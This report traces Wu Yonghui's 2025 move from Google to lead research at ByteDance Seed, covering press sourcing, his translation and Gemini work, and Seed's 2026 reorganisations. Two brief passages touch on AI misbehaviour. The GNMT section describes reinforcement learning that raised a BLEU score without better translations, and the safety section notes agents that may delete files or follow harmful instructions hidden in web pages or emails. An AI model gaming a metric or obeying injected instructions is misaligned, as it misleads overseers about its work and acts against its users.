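# Wu Yonghui's move from Google to lead research at ByteDance Seed

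## What was reported about the appointment in February 2025

Wu Yonghui is an AI researcher who spent 17 years at Google, where he worked on machine translation and on Gemini, a family of large models for text, images and sound. His last position there was as a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. In February 2025 he joined ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, to head foundation research in Seed, the team that builds ByteDance's AI models. For news of the move, reporters relied almost entirely on ByteDance employees and other unnamed people close to the company.

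Wu joined Google as a software engineer in 2008, according to ARPU's *Veteran Google AI Researcher Joins ByteDance to Lead AI Research*, a newsletter summary of the South China Morning Post's first story on the move. Lv, in *China's TikTok Owner Taps Google AI Expert Wu Yonghui*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, wrote that Wu began working in Google Brain, a deep learning research team, in 2014 and was promoted to vice president in September 2023. He also held the title of Google Fellow, which Google reserves for distinguished senior technical staff. ARPU cited Wu's LinkedIn profile for his last position at Google, one of the few details that came from Wu himself. Lv repeated an online rumour that he started at ByteDance on 17 February, and noted that the company had not officially responded.

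### ByteDance, Doubao and Seed

ByteDance, a Beijing company, owns the social media platform Douyin and the news platform Toutiao. It launched Doubao, its AI chatbot for consumers in China, in August 2023, and uses the same name for the models behind it. Peng reported in *China's AI App Monthly Active Users Hit 100 Million in November* that Doubao had 56 million monthly users at the end of November 2024, up from 27.5 million at the end of June. Its nearest rival, Kimi, had around 22 million.

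ByteDance set up Seed in early 2023, after the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT. Later that year, it formed a separate division, Flow, to build applications. Both are separate from the older business units and report directly to the founders, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance's All-In Strategy on AI Development*, which drew on reporting by the Chinese outlet LatePost. The arrangement frees the AI teams from the company's usual rules on pay, growth and staff assessment.

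Seed builds foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, a model learns from vast amounts of data. In post-training, developers shape the model for conversation, reasoning or particular tasks, often through reinforcement learning (RL). This involves scoring the model's outputs and adjusting the model to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Seed's departments roughly match these stages. In a reorganisation that TechNode reported in August 2026, the new departments were Pretrain Data, Horizon RL and two for post-training, one for work products and one for chat.

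Developers can avoid some of this work through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly told Seed in July 2026 that it would not rely on distillation to improve its models, according to TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026).

### The reports and their sources

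The Information, an American technology news site, cited two ByteDance employees with knowledge of the matter, who described Wu as one of the key researchers in charge of Gemini. They also said that he had recently started a job reporting to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, whose other direct reports included all the company's top executives and TikTok's chief, Shou Zi Chew. The employees could well know Wu's place in ByteDance's hierarchy, but they were less well placed to judge what he had done at Google. The description of his new job, to "help lead" AI research and development, was loose.

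The best evidence on reporting lines is in the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure*, because its sources were employees who could look them up in the company's internal system. They found that Wu reported directly to Liang, not to Zhu Wenjia, the head of Seed. Several team leaders who used to report to Zhu now reported to Wu, including Li Hang, head of research and director of ByteDance's AI Lab, and Xiang Liang, who ran applied machine learning and had led the development of the Doubao language model. Huang Wenhao, a co-founder of the Chinese start-up 01.ai who had joined ByteDance in 2024, was also listed under Wu. The records don't explain the change and show little about what Wu had agreed to do.

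Yicai's only source, whom Lv identified only as familiar with the matter, told Lv that Wu and Zhu both belonged to Seed and reported to Liang, with Zhu focusing more on applying models. Lv distinguished this account from claims then circulating online, including one that several of Zhu's technical leaders would move to Wu. That claim appears to have been correct, based on what the South China Morning Post's sources saw in the system.

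TechNode gives the fullest account of the job, summarising a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian. Wu was to take charge of the infrastructure behind ByteDance's large models, meaning the computing systems used to train and run them, and of the design of their algorithms, the methods by which the models learn. The job therefore included a good deal of engineering as well as research. Jiemian likened it to a chief scientist's, but there is no sign in the February coverage that ByteDance gave Wu that title.

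### Whether Wu replaced Zhu

Insiders told GenAI, a Chinese online outlet, that Wu would replace Zhu as head of Seed. Pandaily put this claim in the headline of its article, *ByteDance Adjusts AI Department “Seed”, Yonghui Wu Becomes New Head*, but the article also included a different account from ByteDance. Asked to confirm the story, the company replied that Wu would focus on basic research and Zhu on applying the models, and that both would stay in Seed and report to Liang.

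All the main reports except The Information's include that division of labour, but they attribute it differently. Pandaily credited it to ByteDance itself and TechNode to sources close to the company. The South China Morning Post cited several Chinese media outlets, which relied on one source close to ByteDance, and Yicai cited its own unnamed source. The versions are so alike that they may well come from one background briefing. If so, they are a single piece of evidence that reflects how ByteDance wanted outsiders to see the change.

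The claim that Wu replaced Zhu does not hold up with respect to their titles, because the South China Morning Post and TechNode both still described Zhu as the head of Seed after Wu had arrived. Zhu did not leave either, although he later reported to Wu. In December 2026, the Chinese reporter 王 (2026), in *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*, described a talk that Zhu gave at a ByteDance scholarship ceremony as a leader of the company's post-training work.

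The insiders were closer to the truth than ByteDance about who controlled the work. Zhu had joined ByteDance in 2015, had run research and development for TikTok worldwide, and in 2023 had led the creation of the company's first large language model team. Now several of his senior people reported to someone else. Xiang Liang's move is hard to square with ByteDance's account that research went to Wu and applications to Zhu. As head of applied machine learning, Xiang might have been expected to stay with Zhu, but Xiang, who had led the development of Doubao's language model, went to Wu. Wu appears to have taken over much of the building of current models along with the longer-range research, while Zhu kept his rank and a narrower job.

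### DeepSeek and the timing

Most of the coverage tied the appointment to the rise of DeepSeek, a smaller Chinese AI company. DeepSeek launched its chatbot app on 11 January 2025. Its R1 model, which reasons at length before answering, compared well with some leading models at a much lower cost. Lv (2025) wrote in *ByteDance’s Slow AI Response Puts Chinese Internet Giant at a Disadvantage* that DeepSeek overtook Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, on 28 January. The South China Morning Post cited data from the research firm QuestMobile that also put DeepSeek ahead in daily users by late January. KrASIA's *DeepSeek hit 33.7 million users in January* cited another tracker, Aicpb.com, which put DeepSeek's average for the month at 22.2 million daily users, also ahead of Doubao.

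The lead had ended by August 2025, when Doubao was the most popular AI app in mainland China, with 157 million monthly users, as Chow reported in *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China’s most popular AI app*. Nobody at ByteDance could count on that in February.

Liang addressed the matter at a company-wide meeting on 13 February, four days before Wu's rumoured start. He told staff that the leading AI start-ups had begun work between 2018 and 2021, whereas ByteDance did not discuss models such as OpenAI's GPT in its half-yearly technical reviews until 2023. He pointed out that DeepSeek had not invented long chains of reasoning, since OpenAI had released a model that used them in September 2024. ByteDance, he said, had seen the importance of this change but followed it up too slowly. For 2025, Liang set the goal of pursuing the upper limits of "intelligence" rather than daily users for any one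 product, including Doubao. The priority would be better models, the part of the business Wu had come to run.

Pandaily quoted an insider who thought ByteDance's voice model had done best, while its video model fell short of world-class standards and its language model was "merely average". The insider said the failure to keep pace with DeepSeek was "likely a key reason" for recruiting Wu. This was a guess, and the insider did not claim to have taken part in the decision.

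The dates make the guess less convincing. If Wu did start on 17 February, that was only 20 days after DeepSeek overtook Doubao. In that time ByteDance would have had to approach a Google vice president, agree terms and wait for him to leave a company where he had worked for 17 years. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the talks began before DeepSeek's surge. The surge may still have hastened the appointment or affected how much authority Wu received on arrival. It also gave reporters an obvious way to explain the appointment.

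Liang was already worried before DeepSeek's app came out. In January 2024 he warned employees that the company risked becoming mediocre and had not paid enough attention to groundbreaking AI technology. Ye (2024), in *TikTok owner ByteDance’s chief warns against mediocrity as AI brings disruption*, based its account of the speech on ByteDance's own post about the meeting, so the evidence for it is firmer than for most of the reporting on Wu.

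### Seed Edge

ByteDance had also begun to put more into long-term research before Wu arrived. On 23 January 2025, some three weeks before his rumoured start, it announced Seed Edge, a research programme aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's. ByteDance's *Embarking on the Unknown Frontiers of AI* (2025) promised researchers dedicated computing resources and a longer period before managers would assess their results. It set out five lines of work:

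- reasoning, including reinforcement learning with as much computing power as pre-training uses;
- perception, including models of the world that do not depend on language;
- the joint design of models and the hardware that runs them;
- ways of learning that might be more efficient than present ones, such as an alternative to training models to predict the next piece of text;
- the next source of gains from scale, after larger pre-training runs and more computation at the time of answering.

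TechNode's *ByteDance launches Seed Edge for AI innovation aiming for AGI* (2025), citing LatePost, contrasted Seed Edge with ByteDance's earlier practice of developing models rapidly with fewer resources. Rumours of a ByteDance research institute for large models had circulated in the second half of 2024, and the company had replied that it planned to strengthen such research but had not decided on an independent body. It set up Seed Edge as a virtual project team, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Launches Seed Edge, Doubling Down on AGI Research*. Once there was a workable plan, internal consultation took only a week.

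Pandaily's account of the background centres on ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, and does not mention Wu. People close to the company said Zhang read papers, talked with leading researchers and urged its teams to take up fundamental problems. An investor recalled that by the end of 2023 he was visiting, one by one, people who had written important AI papers, including doctoral students. The dates and published accounts of Seed Edge's origins suggest that Wu joined a company whose founder already wanted more basic research. They do not support crediting Wu with the idea for the programme, although some coverage described it alongside his appointment.

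### Why Wu moved

No known public statement by Wu, Google or ByteDance explains the move. The Korea Times (2025), in its version of the South China Morning Post's story, noted that ByteDance did not answer the Post's request for comment on the restructuring. The reply that Pandaily printed dealt only with the division of work. The motives reported in the press are therefore inferences.

The inference is reasonable for ByteDance, whose chief executive had twice told staff that the company was behind in AI. There is much less evidence about Wu. Pandaily remarked that large Chinese technology companies were becoming more attractive to scientists abroad, and that hiring such people was expensive. These remarks are about the labour market and don't show what ByteDance offered Wu or why he accepted.

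## What Wu's published work at Google shows

Wu's reasons for leaving Google can only be inferred, but papers and technical reports document much of his work there. They cover both algorithms and computing infrastructure, the two parts of his job at ByteDance.

Wu studied at Nanjing University and completed a doctorate at the University of California, Riverside, in 2008, according to Tech Buzz China's profile *WU Yonghui (吴永辉)* (2026). He joined Google that September. His Google Research profile, *Yonghui Wu*, lists his first job there as improving the algorithm that ranks web search results. It dates his move to Google Brain, the company's deep learning team, to January 2015, whereas Lv reported 2014. Either way, he had already worked at Google for more than five years. Tech Buzz China reports that he became a Google Fellow in 2023, the year he also became a vice president.

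### How Google's translation system worked

Wu is the first author of the 2016 paper on Google's Neural Machine Translation system, or GNMT. Until then, Google Translate had used phrase-based translation, the most common practical form of a statistical approach that had dominated the field for decades. Phrase-based software learns from large collections of translated text how words and short phrases correspond, then translates a sentence phrase by phrase and assembles the result. Engineers have to design many of its parts separately, and *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes many of those design choices as brittle.

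Neural machine translation uses a single network that learns the whole mapping from source text to translation. By 2016, researchers had built networks that matched or slightly beat phrase-based systems on public benchmarks. But the networks were slow to train and run, handled rare words badly, and sometimes left part of a sentence untranslated. Most of GNMT's design addresses these problems.

GNMT has an encoder, a decoder and an attention module that links them. The encoder turns the source sentence into a list of vectors (rows of numbers), one for each unit of text. The decoder produces the translation one unit at a time, and each choice depends on the source and on the units already produced. For a source sentence X and a translation Y made up of units y₁ to y_N, the probability of the translation is:

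P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × P(y_N | y₁, …, y_N₋₁, X)

Training adjusts the network to make the human translations in its data as probable as possible.

Before the decoder produces each new unit, the attention module gives every source vector a relevance score. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and passes the weighted average of the vectors to the decoder. The decoder can therefore draw on any part of the source sentence for each unit, which helps with long sentences and with languages that order their words differently.

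The encoder and decoder are stacks of LSTM layers, a type of network that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. Wu and colleagues found that good translation needed deep stacks, but plain stacks worked well only up to four layers, barely at six and very poorly beyond eight. This was probably because the signal used to correct the network shrinks or grows too much as it passes back through many layers. The team added residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output and give the signal a more direct path. With these connections, they used eight layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder.

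The team also designed the model for speed. They put each layer on its own graphics processor (GPU), so that a layer could start work before the one below it had finished. This works only if the lower layer processes the sentence in one direction, so they made only the bottom encoder layer process it in both. Training a basic English-to-French model on 36 million sentence pairs took about six days on 96 GPUs. Google's internal translation data was between 100 and 1,000 times larger than the public sets.

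To handle rare words, the team split text into "wordpieces", a method Google first developed for Japanese and Korean speech recognition. In the paper's example, the headline "Jet makers feud over seat width with big orders at stake", "Jet" becomes "_J" and "et", "feud" becomes "_fe" and "ud", and the other words stay whole. The underscore marks the start of a word, so the software can put the pieces back together. A vocabulary of 8,000 to 32,000 pieces can cover almost any word, including names that never occurred in training.

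The gain appears in BLEU, an automatic score out of 100 for how closely the words and short phrases of a translation match those of a human one. On a public English-to-French test, a model with 32,000 wordpieces scored 38.95, and a model that used whole words scored 37.90. A model that worked letter by letter scored 38.01 but took about five times as long per sentence as the wordpiece model.

To reduce omitted words, the team changed how the system chose between candidate translations. Every added word lowers a translation's total probability, so a plain search favours short outputs. The team adjusted the score for length and penalised candidates for which the model had given too little attention to some source words. On a set of sentences reserved for tuning, the two changes together raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4.

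To make the finished system fast enough for public use, the team stored the network's weights as 8-bit integers instead of more precise numbers. During training, they gradually forced certain internal values into a narrow range so that later rounding would do little harm. They then timed the system translating 6,003 tuning sentences from English to French. A machine with two ordinary processors (CPUs) took 1,322 seconds, and one with a TPU, Google's own AI chip, took 384 seconds. The BLEU score for translation quality was 31.20 on the CPUs and 31.21 on the TPU. The CPUs worked at full precision, though, so the 3.4-fold speed-up reflects both the new chip and the simpler arithmetic.

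### The claim of 60% fewer errors

The headline result was that GNMT reduced translation errors by an average of 60% compared with Google's phrase-based system. Nobody counted errors to obtain this figure. People fluent in both languages rated translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), comparing the old system, GNMT and a human translator side by side. The percentage is the share of the gap between the old system and the human that GNMT closed:

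(GNMT − old system) ÷ (human − old system)

For English to French, that is (5.295 − 4.932) ÷ (5.496 − 4.932), or 0.363 ÷ 0.564, which is 64%.

| Translation | Old system | GNMT | GNMT's gain | Human | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 0.543 | 5.504 | 87% |
| French to English | 5.046 | 5.343 | 0.297 | 5.404 | 83% |
| English to French | 4.932 | 5.295 | 0.363 | 5.496 | 64% |
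| Spanish to English | 4.872 | 5.187 | 0.315 | 5.372 | 63% |
| Chinese to English | 3.694 | 4.263 | 0.569 | 4.636 | 60% |
| English to Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 0.559 | 4.987 | 58% |

The simple average of the six percentages is 69%, so the headline figure does not overstate the improvement by its own measure. But the measure is sensitive to how good the old system was. GNMT gained 0.559 points on English to Chinese and only 0.297 on French to English, yet the percentage is much higher for French to English because the old system was already close to the human score. The percentage also depends on the target. If the target were a perfect 6 instead of the human score, the English-to-French gain would have closed 34% of the gap.

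The test was also easy. For each language pair and direction, it used 500 isolated sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, many of them fairly simple. Wu and colleagues left longer passages and especially difficult cases for later work. The raters gave the human translations only about 5 out of 6 on average. The team acknowledged that raters did not always fully understand the sentences and that the translators varied in skill. A system can come close to such a human score without translating as well as a good professional. Still, GNMT beat the old system in all six comparisons, by 0.3 to 0.6 points, which is good evidence that it translated sentences like these better.

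### A higher score without better translations

The team also tried reinforcement learning. After ordinary training, they scored each of the model's translations by the words and short phrases it shared with a human translation. They then made a translation more likely if its score was above the average for 15 samples from the model.

On the English-to-French test, with eight models combined, this training raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, while the average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. A drop of 0.02 on 500 sentences is too small to show that the training did harm, but the ratings did not rise with BLEU. Wu and colleagues offered three possible reasons: the sample was small, the BLEU gain may have been too slight for people to notice, and BLEU may not match what people value in a translation. They left the training out of their experiments on Google's production data.

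That was a sensible decision. Reinforcement learning can still raise a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure.

### What replaced GNMT's design

Another architecture soon replaced GNMT's. In 2017 a group that included Łukasz Kaiser, one of GNMT's authors, but not Wu, introduced the Transformer, which drops the step-by-step LSTM layers and relies on attention throughout. It can process all the positions in a training text at once, so it makes much better use of parallel hardware. Google built its Gemini models as decoder-only Transformers, according to the model card in the revised edition of its technical report, *Gemini* (2023). By 2025, Wu's experience of turning a research model into a fast, widely used service was more useful to an employer than his knowledge of GNMT's design.

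### Wu's role in Gemini

The first edition of the *Gemini* report, from December 2023, lists Wu as "Co-Lead, Text", a role he shared with Rohan Anil and Sebastian Borgeaud. They were among 36 named leads, whose areas included vision, audio, data, safety and operations. The report defines a lead as someone responsible for a sub-team throughout the project. Jeffrey Dean and Oriol Vinyals were the overall technical leads, and Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu led the programme as a whole.

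The revised edition, last updated in May 2025, lists Wu as one of four "Overall Gemini App Technical Leads", and a footnote still lists him as text co-lead. The Gemini app is Google's chatbot, the same kind of product as ByteDance's Doubao. The extra title need not mean a promotion, because the revised edition covers the app's teams in much more detail than the first. But it does show that Wu's experience included a consumer product as well as the models underneath it. The first edition listed the app's other three technical leads, Adam Sadovsky, Quoc Le and Trevor Strohman, only as contributors, the category for people partially involved.

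The Information described Wu as "one of the key researchers in charge" of Gemini. The contributor lists support this if it means that he was in charge of a major part of the project, but not if it means that he ran Gemini.

Gemini's most publicised result was on text. The largest model, Gemini Ultra, scored 90.0% on MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge across many subjects, and Google presented this as the first score at the level of human experts. The score relied on a method in which the model worked through each question 32 times and gave the majority answer if enough of its attempts agreed. Otherwise it gave its single most likely answer. With single answers alone, Gemini Ultra scored 84.0%, slightly below the 84.2% of OpenAI's GPT-4, which reached 87.3% with the 32-attempt method. Anil and colleagues do not say who devised the method, so neither the result nor its presentation can be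 attributed to Wu in particular.

### Other papers

Wu's other papers cover a wide range. Google Research lists work on speech recognition, synthetic speech, dialogue systems and translation for a further thousand languages, as well as three projects closer to the building of large models:

- *Pathways* (2022) describes software that coordinates training across thousands of AI chips. In a test on 2,048 TPUs, it kept the chips almost fully occupied, as well as the best existing systems did. Google later used Pathways to train Gemini.
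- *Sparsely Activated Language Models are Efficient In-Context Learners* (2022) presents GLaM, a language model that uses only some of its parameters for any given piece of text. The largest version had 1.2 trillion parameters, about seven times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, but training it took a third of the energy.
- *CoCa* (2022) combines two ways of training a model on images and text, matching pictures to their captions and writing captions for them. After further training, it classified 91.0% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test, which was a record at the time.

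These papers fit the job at ByteDance well. *Pathways* is about infrastructure, *GLaM* about getting more from a given amount of computing power, and *CoCa* about models that handle more than text. All are collaborations, and Wu's part is clearer from some author lists than from others.

### What authorship can show

GNMT lists Wu first among its 31 authors. The first author in this field usually did the most work or led it, but the paper does not describe who did what. The team adapted wordpieces from earlier work at Google, so it would be wrong to credit Wu with inventing them.

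Wu's name comes last on several later papers, a position that often goes to a senior researcher who directed the work. *Pathways* lists its authors alphabetically, so his position there doesn't indicate his role. The 2023 report on PaLM 2, Google's best model before Gemini, also lists most names alphabetically, but it puts Slav Petrov and Wu at the end, out of sequence, which probably does indicate a senior role. Gemini's author lists, which run to hundreds of people, give job titles but put the names within each role in random order and describe contributions within a role as equal.

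Many of the same people appear throughout these papers. Dean and Vinyals, Gemini's overall technical leads, were GNMT authors, as were Quoc Le and Melvin Johnson, who led Gemini's instruction tuning. The papers are strong evidence that Wu could help to lead large projects within this group, using Google's chips, data and software, but much weaker evidence of what he contributed alone or how well he would do with a different team.

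## How Seed changed under Wu, from internal emails and staff accounts

At ByteDance, Wu took over a team that others had built. Public information about how he changed it comes mostly from staff who spoke to two Chinese outlets, LatePost and 36Kr, and from internal emails that reached the press. *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*, a December 2026 article on the technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), compiles many of these accounts and puts Seed's size at about 1,000 people.

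### The changes of 2025

According to LatePost, Wu spoke individually with more than 100 of Seed's core researchers and found many talented people in groups that did not work together smoothly. This was partly because ByteDance let teams try different technical approaches at the same time and decided later which to back. In 2024, for example, one group was developing a video model called Seaweed while another, in the older AI Lab, worked on PixelDance with a different method.

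This kind of competition is useful while nobody knows which approach will work. It is less suited to training a large foundation model, because different teams provide the data, algorithms and infrastructure, and a fault in any of these can hold up the whole run.

During 2025 Seed divided its research into three levels. Edge covers long-term exploration, Focus covers the next generation of models, and Base covers the training and delivery of current ones. The division should give people on uncertain projects some protection from release deadlines. ByteDance had launched Seed Edge before Wu arrived, so the division was not entirely new. Wu also pushed teams to share data and code. Some teams that had met only once every three months moved to monthly reports, and some core teams began to talk about every two weeks. LatePost's account of these changes is fairly credible because staff could easily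 observe them, but it is harder to judge from outside whether people cooperated better.

In October 2025 Zhu Wenjia began reporting to Wu instead of to Liang Rubo. *字节Seed大重组*, an outside contributor's commentary in 钛媒体, also notes this change. Zhu and Wu had held equal standing in February, but Wu now oversaw the application of the models as well as the research.

### A stalled training run and a larger video model

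Despite these changes, training of the next Doubao model became unstable in the second half of 2025 as the model grew, and for a time it could hardly continue. Several teams spent about three months changing the model's architecture and training data, LatePost reported. ByteDance released Doubao 2.0 shortly before the Chinese New Year holiday in February 2026.

In this episode, several teams worked on one problem together, as Wu wanted, but one researcher's account suggests that decisions at Seed were still slow under him. Gu Quanquan, who left ByteDance in June 2026, told LatePost's podcast that some technical proposals had been available for months, and that the team still chose the original one after long discussion and testing. Gu spoke on the record, unlike most of LatePost's sources.

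In the same period, Seed decided more quickly how large to make a video model. According to 36Kr, a researcher named Zeng Yan proposed at a team dinner in late 2025 training a video model with at least 200 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Some colleagues worried about the cost and the risk of failure, and thought 100 billion would be safer. At the formal review, Wu backed the larger model, as did Zhou Chang, who led work on image and video generation. ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, and it attracted wide attention.

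This is a rare report of Wu taking a side on a specific technical question. It shows that he was willing to accept a large risk on the advice of a researcher who had joined ByteDance straight from university in 2021. But the idea was Zeng's, and Zeng had been working on video generation since before Wu arrived. The success of Seedance 2.0 also doesn't prove that 200 billion parameters was the right choice, because better data or methods could explain it too. ByteDance suspended the launch of one video model after copyright disputes with Hollywood, according to The Information's *ByteDance Suspends Launch of Video AI Model After Copyright Disputes With Hollywood*.

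### The reorganisation of August 2026

In August 2026 Seed created four departments for its foundation models, and their heads all report to Wu. The fullest description in English, a machine-translated news item carried by the brokerage Webull, garbles some of the names. 钛媒体 gives the names in Chinese.

| Department | Head | Where it came from | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain Data | Li Chenggang | Separate data teams for text, code, visual understanding and speech | Data for a new "Omni" model and for a very large model |
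| Horizon RL | Tang Shengyu | Groups in post-training, reasoning and visual understanding | Reinforcement learning to raise the models' basic intelligence |
| Product Posttrain-Work | Qin Yujia | A new department for part of post-training | Models for business use, especially agents for office work |
| Product Posttrain-Chat | Zhu Wenjia | Zhu's Application team, under a new name | Conversation models for consumers |

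The two mergers address the problem Wu reportedly found in 2025. When text, code, images and speech have separate data teams, each team can set its own standards and nobody is responsible for the overall mix. This matters more when a single model handles all four. Reinforcement learning had a similar problem, because groups in different parts of Seed were working on related methods. 钛媒体 describes the aim of the mergers as combining similar work and reducing overlap.

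The split in post-training has a different purpose. A model for office work has to use software and finish tasks with many steps, while a chatbot has to hold a good conversation, and training for one does not necessarily help the other. The Work department also supplies models for tasks in Doubao, so the two departments overlap and, according to Webull's item, work together.

The change reduced Zhu's standing further. He had once headed Seed and now ran one of four departments, on the same level as Qin, who had joined in July 2024 through a recruitment programme for new doctoral graduates.

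Responsibilities at Seed were still shifting. Zhou Chang gained control of robotics research in June 2026, according to AASTOCKS's *ByteDance Reportedly Restructures Seed Architecture, Further Centralizes Mgmt of Robotics R&D Resources*, citing LatePost. Two months later, Seed moved his work on models that combine vision and language into the main language model group. 字母榜's *张楠退场，字节“换血”抗焦虑* (2026), a commentary on ByteDance's personnel changes, presents that move as a reason he left in October.

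Wu also did not gain control of everything that goes into the models. 字母榜 reports that in August ByteDance made AI data and safety a top-level department alongside Seed. The department's new head, who does not report to Wu, took over from the founder of a team that bought data around the world, labelled it and checked that its use was lawful. Seed's Pretrain Data department presumably depends on that work.

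### The safety department

On 13 October 2026 The Paper, a Shanghai news site, reported an internal email announcing another department, Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Yan Lin, who according to 钛媒体 had been in charge of calibrating the Doubao model, leads it and reports to Wu. Members of Seed's Responsible AI team and some of the Chat staff moved into it. Seed had already named a separate head for AI safety in August.

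"Alignment" means making a model behave as people intend and within safety limits. "Preparedness" means getting ready for risks that more capable models may bring, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) lists the department's tasks as written specifications for model behaviour, safety evaluations, alignment training, protective systems and risk monitoring. Seed also plans to work more openly with outside researchers and independent evaluators.

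Much of the concern is about agents, which are models that carry out tasks with other software. In June 2026 Seed released Seed 2.1, which can handle files, call tools, write code and set up the environment the code runs in. An agent that misunderstands a request may delete a file or send the wrong message, rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot would. It may also follow harmful instructions hidden in a web page or an email. In *字节Seed单设安全部门*, an analysis for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, 郑 connects the safety department with the shift to agents and with rules that Chinese regulators issued in May 2026. Under those rules, users keep the final decision over what an agent does, and the agent may not go beyond what they have authorised.

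ByteDance also has a commercial reason. 杨 (2026), in *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险*, reports a judgement inside Seed that safety and alignment will decide whether companies can use its models at scale. 财新网's *字节跳动单独设立大模型安全部门 把控智能体风险* (2026) attributes the department's aims to ByteDance, so a leaked email is not the only source for them. However, these are the company's stated aims and are weak evidence of Wu's own views on safety.

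The Paper described Seed as the first frontier AI laboratory in China to set up a separate department for safety and alignment. Several outlets repeated this without adding evidence. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) attributes the claim to The Paper. IT之家's *国内首家，字节Seed设立单独的大模型安全与对齐部门* (2026) credits Sina Tech for an almost identically worded claim, which suggests a shared source. According to 杨, the reasoning is that most Chinese model teams leave safety to their company's general compliance system. That leaves room for exceptions, and the reports do not list the laboratories compared. The claim also depends on what counts as a frontier laboratory and as a separate department. It may correctly describe how the laboratories are organised, but it is not evidence that ByteDance does more safety work than its Chinese competitors.

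More importantly, 郑 noted in October that ByteDance had not disclosed whether the department takes part in decisions to release a model, or whether it can demand more tests or delay a feature. By comparison, Anthropic's published safety policy sets capability levels at which the company must strengthen its protections. 郑 wanted similar detail from Seed on which models the evaluations cover, how outside tests fit into the release process, and what happens after a bad result.

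Yan's position under Wu puts safety staff close to the people who train the models, where they can influence the work early. But Wu is also responsible for improving and releasing the models, so he would have to weigh a warning from Yan against his own schedule.

### How far Seed is from the frontier

On its website, ByteDance Seed describes Seed 2.1 as an agent for real productive work and Seed 2.0 as an advance in understanding text and images together. These descriptions include no scores. According to 字母榜, Seed 2.1 was still the last major update to the main model at the start of December 2026, nearly six months after its release.

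At a recent meeting of all AI staff, Zhang Yiming reportedly said that ByteDance could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but would not catch up until 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. Bloomberg first reported the remark, citing people familiar with the matter, and *张一鸣：字节有能力与 Anthropic 和 OpenAI 竞争，但追平前沿最早要到 2029 年* (杨, 2026) summarised that report on 12 November. The Paper published the same remark later that day, citing several informed sources of its own. Bloomberg and The Paper give the same dates, so the remark is better supported than most accounts of what happens inside Seed.

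The accounts differ on how much Seed lacked data for pre-training its language models. In 杨's summary of Bloomberg, Zhang said that Seed had several orders of magnitude less than leading competitors. The Paper says only that Seed still had too little. In a talk on 3 December, the text of which 王 published, Zhu cited industry estimates that the leading laboratories use nearly 200 trillion tokens (small units of text), which he described as several times what Chinese companies have. If those estimates are right, a gap of even two orders of magnitude would leave Seed with only about 2 trillion tokens. Zhu's version is more plausible, and Zhang or someone who heard him may have exaggerated the gap that Bloomberg reported.

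Zhu said the gap is expensive to close because at least half of the 200 trillion tokens may be synthetic, meaning that models wrote them. To get 100 trillion usable tokens, a developer might have to generate 1,000 trillion and discard nine-tenths. A company with less computing power therefore also ends up with less data.

Seed's answer is to build a much larger model and collect more data for it. In August 2026, according to DoNews' *字节Seed*, ByteDance was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, under the direction of Xiang Liang and Shen Ke. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) said the plan was at an early stage. By November, The Paper was citing foreign reports that Seed had begun pre-training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters, about the size of Anthropic's largest. Zhu gave no number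 but confirmed that the next model would be significantly larger. He argued that large models can learn from valuable information that is rare in the training data, and that small models do well on everyday tasks but poorly on unusual ones. He also said that Seed's pre-training error had fallen quickly in 2026, which would be a good sign, but he gave no figures.

### The refusal to distil

ByteDance could close some of the gap sooner through distillation, but in July 2026 Zhang ruled out relying on it, even if Seed fell behind competitors for a while. TechNode noted that the report described a statement at a Seed meeting, not a company-wide ban on all distillation.

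Zhu gave two reasons in December. He expects distillation to become less useful because models will do more of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of readable text, leaving less for another developer to copy. The reason he considered more important is that distillation hides whether a team's own work is any good. If Seed adds several trillion tokens of another model's output in post-training, the finished model improves quickly, but researchers can no longer tell whether their pre-training was better than last time. They also don't know how the other developer made the data, so they learn little about making their own.

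The second argument is strong for a laboratory that wants to lead eventually, but weaker for one that mainly needs a competitive product next quarter. Zhu admitted that the policy could leave ByteDance in a very passive position if its own technology fell behind. The company can also cite the policy as a flattering explanation for already being behind, and outsiders cannot check how much of the gap the policy explains.

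### How much of this is Wu's work

The reports give Wu most of the credit for Seed's organisation. LatePost's sources describe him as the person who questioned researchers and pushed teams to share their work, and the departments created in 2026 report to him. His role in developing the models is less clear, apart from the decision on video.

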